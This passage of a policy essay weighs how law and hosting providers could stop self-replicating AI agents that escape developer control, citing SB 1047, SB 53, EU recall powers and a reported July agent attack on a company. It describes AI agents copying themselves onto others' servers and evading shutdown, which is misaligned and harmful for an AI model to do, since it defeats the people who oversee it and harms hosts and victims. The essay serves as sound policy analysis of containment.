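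A legal duty to keep an off switch would not fill this gap either. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required one, along with yearly outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July attack. But a California State Assembly analysis of an early version of SB 53 describes the shutdown ability as applying to models under the developer's control. An off switch could have helped OpenAI in July, but it would not shut down a copy running on somebody else's machine.

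The EU has stronger powers over companies, but they have the same limit. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall could force a company to stop offering a model in Europe, but it would not delete the weights from a server whose owner did not know they were there.

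Under ordinary law, a court might still hold a developer liable for negligence if poor security let a model escape, and California's attorney general is already investigating the July attack. But a ruling would only settle who was to blame, probably years later. If the agent ran on an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded, investigators might never learn who started it. Stopping it would then fall to whoever found it, most likely a hosting company that had no part in creating it.

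### What stronger powers would cost

If hosts and internet providers had to disconnect suspected agents, they would disconnect some innocent customers. If a cloud company with a million customers used a detection program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand each month, it would flag about a thousand innocent customers a month, perhaps without finding a single agent. OpenAI can pause one of its own tests on suspicion and lose a few hours of research, but a cloud company that disconnected a hospital on suspicion could endanger patients.

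NCSC New Zealand and its partners suggest recording when and why each block began, so that staff can explain it and correct mistakes. They also suggest that internet providers offer stricter filters as an option for customers. For a suspected agent, a host could call the customer first, or cut off only the server's outgoing connections. This would take longer, but it would be reasonable unless the server was doing obvious harm.

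Identity checks reduce privacy even when they work. Journalists and political dissidents sometimes have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names, and a collection of identity documents attracts thieves. Searching customers' servers for agents would be more intrusive. A host can see that a processor is busy or a bill has jumped without reading anyone's files, but it usually has to read them to find out which model is running. It would make sense to require stronger grounds for reading files, such as a complaint from a victim or the account holder's consent.

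Small hosts would find these duties hardest to meet. A host with five employees can't keep staff on call all night the way a large cloud company can. If complying cost too much, small hosts might close or sell their capacity to resellers who asked fewer questions. Arnold and Llerena propose making reporting easier for AI developers by letting them send a brief notice at first and the details after the incident is over. The same approach could work for hosts.

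Lawmakers face a harder choice with open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A law that required them to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban publishing weights. That would take models away from researchers and small companies, including those who have used them to study self-replication. It would also leave the models already in circulation, as Wiener himself acknowledges.

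California's legislature limited most of SB 53's duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It acknowledged that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further laws might then be needed. Small models that can copy themselves may pose such risks sooner than the legislature expected.

Experts had doubts about legal remedies even before the July attack. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of measures. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. Some may have changed their minds now that AI agents have attacked a real company.
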